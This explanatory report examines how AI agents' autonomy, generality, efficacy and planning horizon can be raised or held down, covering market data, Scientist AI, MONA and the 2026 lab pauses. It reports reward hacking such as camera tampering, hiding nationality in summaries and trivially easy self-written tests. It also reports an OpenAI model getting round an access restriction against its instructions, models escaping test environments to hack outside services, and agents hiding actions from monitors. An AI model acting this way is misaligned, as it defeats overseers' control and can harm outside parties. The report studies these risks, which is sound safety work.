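Suppose the required rate is 80% and an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 74% of three-step tasks and 83% of four-step tasks. Its autonomy is 4, although it misses the required rate on three-step tasks. This can happen because the number of steps is an imperfect guide to difficulty. When the researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, it judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 83% of cases.

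By this definition, an agent that is only allowed to read files could still be highly autonomous, because the formula measures what the agent can do rather than what its owner allows. Pan and colleagues instead measure permission, by counting the steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. A company could buy an agent that scores high on the first measure and restrict it so that it scores low on the second.

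Even agents' capabilities were fairly limited. In most fields outside computing, business and office work, Wang and colleagues found hardly any tasks with more than six steps, so the benchmarks can't show whether agents could handle longer ones. In software engineering, where the evidence is best, success rates dropped sharply as tasks became more complex.

### What workers want

The employer usually chooses the agent that employees have to work with. Employers and employees may disagree about how autonomous it should be, since an agent that saves the employer hours of labour may threaten the worker's job. In the deployments Pan and colleagues studied, even agents that served outside customers typically supported experts, who made the final check.

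Some workers find constant checking tiresome. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said in an interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026) that people grow tired of approving each action, and that in Anthropic's tests a second Claude reviewed actions more safely than people did. He has a product to promote, but the complaint fits the habits of experienced Claude Code users, who seem to want to skip routine approvals while keeping the power to step in. Most of them probably write software, where mistakes are easy to spot, so workers in other fields may want closer control.

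Data from Salesforce, which sells business software and agents, are harder to interpret. *The Agentic Enterprise Index* shows that conversations between employees and agents contained 35% more exchanges at the end of the first half of 2025 than at the start. Salesforce takes this as a sign of deeper engagement, but it could also mean that employees needed more attempts to get what they wanted. Conversation length is a poor substitute for asking workers which tasks they would hand over completely.

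### Three markets in 2026

Coding agents are the best evidence of demand that raises autonomy and generality together. Claude Code's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached 1 billion dollars in November 2025 and 2.5 billion by February 2026, according to inter.capital, an investor's page. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, also gives 2.5 billion. Anthropic's total revenue was 16.29 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which draws on the prospectus. That total reflects strong demand for the models, but it doesn't separate out demand for autonomous work.

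Claude Code has since spread beyond programming. Sacra, another investment research firm, describes customers using it for documentation, analysis and creating files. Cherny said that a doctor, an electrician and a carpenter were among the winners of an Anthropic programming contest, and that people who don't write software were learning the command line just to use the agent.

Anthropic built a separate agent, Claude Cowork, for general office work. It made Cowork available on phones and the web in July 2026, according to *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* (Hale, 2026), and moved it into Claude's ordinary chat window in September, according to *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* (Wheatley, 2026). The models behind Claude Code were already general, so Anthropic could widen the product without building a new kind of model. However, non-coding users of Anthropic's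 enterprise product don't yet spend much, averaging under 75 dollars a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

AI agents in customer service often act alone, but only within one company's business. Customer service was the most common use of agents on Salesforce's platform in the first half of 2025. The accounting firm 1-800-Accountant reported that its agent resolved up to 60% of incoming requests, including questions about the status of tax returns.

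Agents passed 22% of cases to a person in the first quarter of 2025 and 32% in the second. Salesforce argues that agents were getting better at recognising when a case needs a person, but companies may also have given agents harder cases, or more customers may have asked for a human. About two thirds of cases still stayed with the agent in the second quarter, although some customers in those cases may have given up. The data cover only businesses that used agents every month, so they leave out companies that tried agents and stopped.

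More recent figures show rapid growth but don't isolate customer service. Salesforce counted 7.2 billion "Agentic Work Units," its own measure, from August to October 2026, nearly half of all the units it had ever recorded. The count now includes Fin and Qualified, which Salesforce recently added to its range. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) gives 4 billion as the restated figure for an earlier period, and notes that the total covers AI features as well as agents. Salesforce earlier reported about $3.9 billion in combined annual recurring revenue from Agentforce and Data 360, a data product. That is about 8% of the revenue it expects this year, so agents alone must account for less.

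Salesforce also sells a general assistant, Slackbot, which is part of its workplace messaging app Slack. Slackbot had more than 2 million monthly users in the same quarter, up 75% from the quarter before. A customer can buy a narrow agent for its support desk and a general assistant for its staff from the same company, much as in the worked example.

There is much less evidence about general consumer assistants with an agent mode, such as ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic's growth is a poor guide to consumer demand, because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for use. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott says that Claude isn't competitive as a consumer platform. Subscriptions are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's Pro and Max plans cover both chat and Claude Code, and a subscriber may want breadth, autonomy or neither in particular.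 If a company puts an agent in every chat window, we learn what it hopes to sell but still don't know how often people let the agent act.

### What demand pushes together and what it keeps apart

Demand raises autonomy and task length together most clearly in coding. Cherny named longer tasks and running several agents at once among the team's main goals, and a customer who has to approve every step gains little from either. Anthropic also has a financial incentive to sell long unsupervised runs rather than short answers, because it charges businesses for the amount of text its models process. But customers care about the cost of a finished task, and competition limits how much extra processing they will pay for. Rijo reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

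Buyers often give agents autonomy but limit their efficacy. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that investigates software faults by itself but can only read the systems it examines, and engineers decide what to change. Other teams let agents write code in an isolated environment, where automatic checks run before anything reaches the live system. The companies can then allow more unsupervised steps because each step can do less harm. When an agent does act on the world directly, the action may be small and easy to reverse. For example, Kell describes an agent at the property firm JLL that adjusts a building's temperature after a tenant complains.

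Whether autonomy and generality rise together depends on how much work it takes to check results in each new field. Programmers had tests before coding agents arrived, so a more autonomous agent needed little extra checking. A support agent that moved from tax returns to medical bills would need new data, new tests and probably a new assessment of who is liable. Capital One's dealership agent and Waymo's cars fit this pattern, since each works without help in a field where its owner has tested it.

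General assistants are instead gaining efficacy as software companies open their systems to them. Salesforce now sells access to its platform through outside AI tools, and some editions include capacity for personal agents that act for individual users, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Salesforce reports that weekly calls through one such connection, the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to link models to other software), grew more than sixfold in a quarter. With this access, an employee's general assistant may be able to change customer records as well as discuss them. Its efficacy grows with each system the employee connects, even if the model stays the same and the employee still approves every change.

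## Can developers raise one dimension while holding the others down?

A company that disconnects its AI assistant from the customer database immediately lowers the assistant's efficacy without making the model less general. Developers can't remove goal-directedness or shorten the planning horizon as easily, because a model acquires both largely in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make an agent less dangerous, including restricting its knowledge to one field, reducing the actions it can take and limiting how far ahead it can plan. Its main proposal is instead to combine very broad knowledge with no goals.

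### Broad knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues call this system *Scientist AI*. It has a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They argue that it could predict how a deceptive agent will behave without being an agent itself.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for the central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and estimates how probable the statement is given the evidence. Two features of its training should keep it from acquiring goals.

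One is how developers prepare the data. Software would turn a web page that says "this drug is safe" into a record that a certain author made this claim on a certain date, and would treat only information such as measurements, proofs and the results of computations as fact. The Predictor would then have to work out whether the drug is safe as part of explaining why the author said so. The Predictor would treat the goals people express in text as evidence about those people, whereas a model that learns to continue their text may learn to imitate their drives.

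In *consequence-invariant* training, developers score a model's predictions only against a fixed dataset, never by what happens after someone uses them. Ordinary chatbots, by contrast, learn partly from human ratings of their answers, which rewards them for influencing the raters.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor forecasts a 70% chance of going up, that becomes the true chance, so a Predictor with a goal could push the number towards, say, 5. Their symmetry condition rules this out, because any upward push at −3 has to match a downward push at 3, so there can be no push at 0. But a Predictor that always pushed the number back to 0 would satisfy the condition. How much protection the condition gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has.

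Their main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar training score, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share by. To use invented numbers, if one in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both $R$ and $C$ to be small, but no measurements.

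It is therefore unknown how much performance Scientist AI gives up. So far, its data preparation has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. One likely disadvantage is that the Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't learn from new observations until the next training run. Gwern's argument that agents learn faster by choosing their own experiments applies here, although Bengio and colleagues expect that people could use the Predictor's probabilities to design experiments.

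However, developers can put a good predictor into the same kind of loop that turns a language model into an agent. A short program could list 50 plans, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to double a firm's profits, carry out the most promising one and start again. A more accurate Predictor would make a better agent.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor can be part of an agent. They put any goals in separate code, the *scaffold*, where people can inspect them, and have the Predictor check the scaffold's proposed actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The check compares the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without the action. If harm has a 1% chance without the action and a 2% chance with it, the difference is about 0.70, so a threshold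 of 0.5 would block the action and a threshold of 1 would allow it.

This keeps goal-directedness out of the Predictor but not out of the system around it. The 2026 argument does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds, and anyone with access to the Predictor could write a loop without the check. Scientist AI would still be an improvement if hidden goals are the main danger, because a goal written in code is easier to find than one a model has learned.

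### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep planning horizons short in agents that do pursue goals. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its developers didn't want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value $v$ of everything that follows. MONA replaces that second term with an overseer's estimate, $r^A$, of how useful the action will be later:

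$$\text{ordinary: } r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s')], \qquad \text{MONA: } r(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

The simplest of the three experiments is a grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects the box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. It can also block the camera with a box and then score with both boxes. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the tampering route takes 25, they earn 0.90 and 1.75 points, so ordinary training favours tampering. Under MONA, the agent's early moves get no credit for later points, and the overseer sees no reason to approve of blocking the camera.

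In the second experiment, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

In the third experiment, the model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each one from its summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. With MONA, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

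MONA can reduce an agent's performance because the agent can't easily learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert players before they recognised it as brilliant, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they consider easier to detect and correct.

The quality of the overseer's foresight also matters. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, starts with the original researchers' published data for a neural-network agent. With ordinary training, the agent tampered with the camera in 91.5% of games. With MONA, it never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. The overseer in that version had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced this foresight with a learned estimate, the best agent still never tampered but behaved as intended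 in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the poor result may mostly reflect too little training.

One way the longer horizon can return is through the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed copy of the model, the model learned to pass nationality to that copy. So approval has to be based on what the overseer expects, not on the actual outcomes. Developers also have a reason to extend the horizon themselves, since longer horizons tended to improve performance in Camera Dropbox, though they also made tampering more common. With a noisy overseer, a range of horizons still gave good results without tampering.

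A language model may also learn to plan from the many human plans in its training text, and MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning adds. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still pursue a multi-step hack for other reasons. MONA separates planning horizon from goal-directedness in small experiments, with two steps for the language models and at most 50 in Heath's version of the game. These experiments don't show that developers can keep the horizon short in a frontier model that works for days.

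### Many bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get very advanced abilities from a large collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service would have limited time and resources to do a bounded task, such as translating documents, designing circuits, or developing new services as people needed them. The collection would have great generality, but each service would have a short planning horizon and little autonomy.

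Dividing the work among separate services lowers performance. If a job is handed over ten times and each handover loses something important 2% of the time, about 18% of jobs go wrong. A single agent would keep the whole job in memory. But each handover gives someone a chance to check the work, so a company might prefer the services even if they are slower.

Critics such as the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that work like running a company divides neatly into bounded tasks, and expected more unified agents to eventually do it better. Drexler later wrote that, under his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He aimed to show that highly capable AI could also take a more manageable form.

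Deployed products partly support him. Most of the agents Pan and colleagues studied follow a fixed workflow, which is close to a chain of bounded services. But the same general model often does every step, so the limits are in the workflow, and a developer can remove them without training anything. The limits can also fail while every component keeps to its task. Carlsmith imagines a chief executive made up of four programs that pursues higher earnings, although none of the programs does so alone.

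### Any two of three

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with two of the three could still be extremely useful. Intelligence here means roughly how well a system does the tasks it takes on, which is closer to capability than to any of the five dimensions of agenticness. The rule needs a way to tell the three apart, so it helps to try it on existing kinds of system:

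| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Robotaxi | High | Low | Moderate |
| Chatbot with its tools switched off | Low | High | High |
| Agent given a long job on an isolated computer | High | High | High |

The last two rows can describe the same model, so autonomy is easy to distinguish from the other two dimensions but also easy to change. A regulator could approve a chatbot as an adviser, and a customer could run it in a loop the same day. The rule would have to apply to each deployment, or limit who may have access to a very capable general model.

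Generality and intelligence are much harder to tell apart in language models, because a model that ranks high in one field usually ranks high in the others. Other systems can have one without the other, as AlphaFold does. In practice, Aguirre's three-way limit would require the developer of a frontier language model to keep its autonomy low or train a narrower model.

The cutoffs also matter. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools would already have reached a limit set at grade 3 but not one set at grade 4.

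The loss to society is uncertain, but it might be smaller than the gap between Sytsma's Tool World and Agent World, because Aguirre's rule would allow general advisers, whereas Tool World has only narrow systems.

### What companies lowered in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes these problems in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also took actions its users hadn't authorised. In one test, its instructions were to post results only on OpenAI's internal chat, but the benchmark's rules were to post them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour finding a way around the restriction on outside access. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly.

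OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop the model and alert the user. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, which it says kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed minor. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted, but it had restored limited access several weeks before July 20.

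The company thus lowered the model's autonomy without shortening the tasks it could work on, which suggests that developers can set the two separately. But the incident also shows that raising one dimension can raise another. The restriction had worked on earlier models partly because they stopped trying. A more persistent model could affect more of the outside world under the same permissions, so greater goal-directedness raised its efficacy. The newer model may also have been better at finding weaknesses, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the difference came from skill and how much from persistence.

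In July, OpenAI's models also broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools, and it paused some training for two weeks. When it announced this in August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

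A second suspension followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that from September 20 the suspension covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. That fits OpenAI's later statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1.

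Suspending tool use lowers efficacy immediately without changing generality, which makes it the clearest case of separate control among these events. But the suspension lasted only 11 days. Much of the work that makes these models valuable to OpenAI requires tools, and the company says that tightening its security came at great cost and delayed its research.

Efficacy didn't return to its old level, because OpenAI continued to block internet access when training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). How well such a block holds depends on the models' skill. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, but more capable models may find others. METR and Redwood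 Research, another AI safety group, found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools and had concluded that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. The company was relying more on supervision, which limits autonomy, as well as on barriers that limit efficacy.

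OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of its persistence. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later, on November 17, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026). The release suggests that OpenAI found an acceptable balance, but it's unclear whether the company made the model less persistent or just better at respecting limits. Exame also reports claims by OpenAI and Anthropic employees that some unreleased models are both more capable and harder to control.

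Proposals later in November would slow capability as a whole. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common ceiling that companies wouldn't pass until they could monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a sample of OpenAI's code, the prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (lower is better). But training after the text-prediction stage can make a model more capable without changing this number. A company could stay under a ceiling based on this measure and still use reinforcement learning to make its agents more persistent. This is one reason to combine several measures, as Pachocki proposes.

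Anthropic then postponed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company needed time to strengthen its safeguards. He said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and the delay doesn't lower any dimension of agenticness in the models Anthropic already has.
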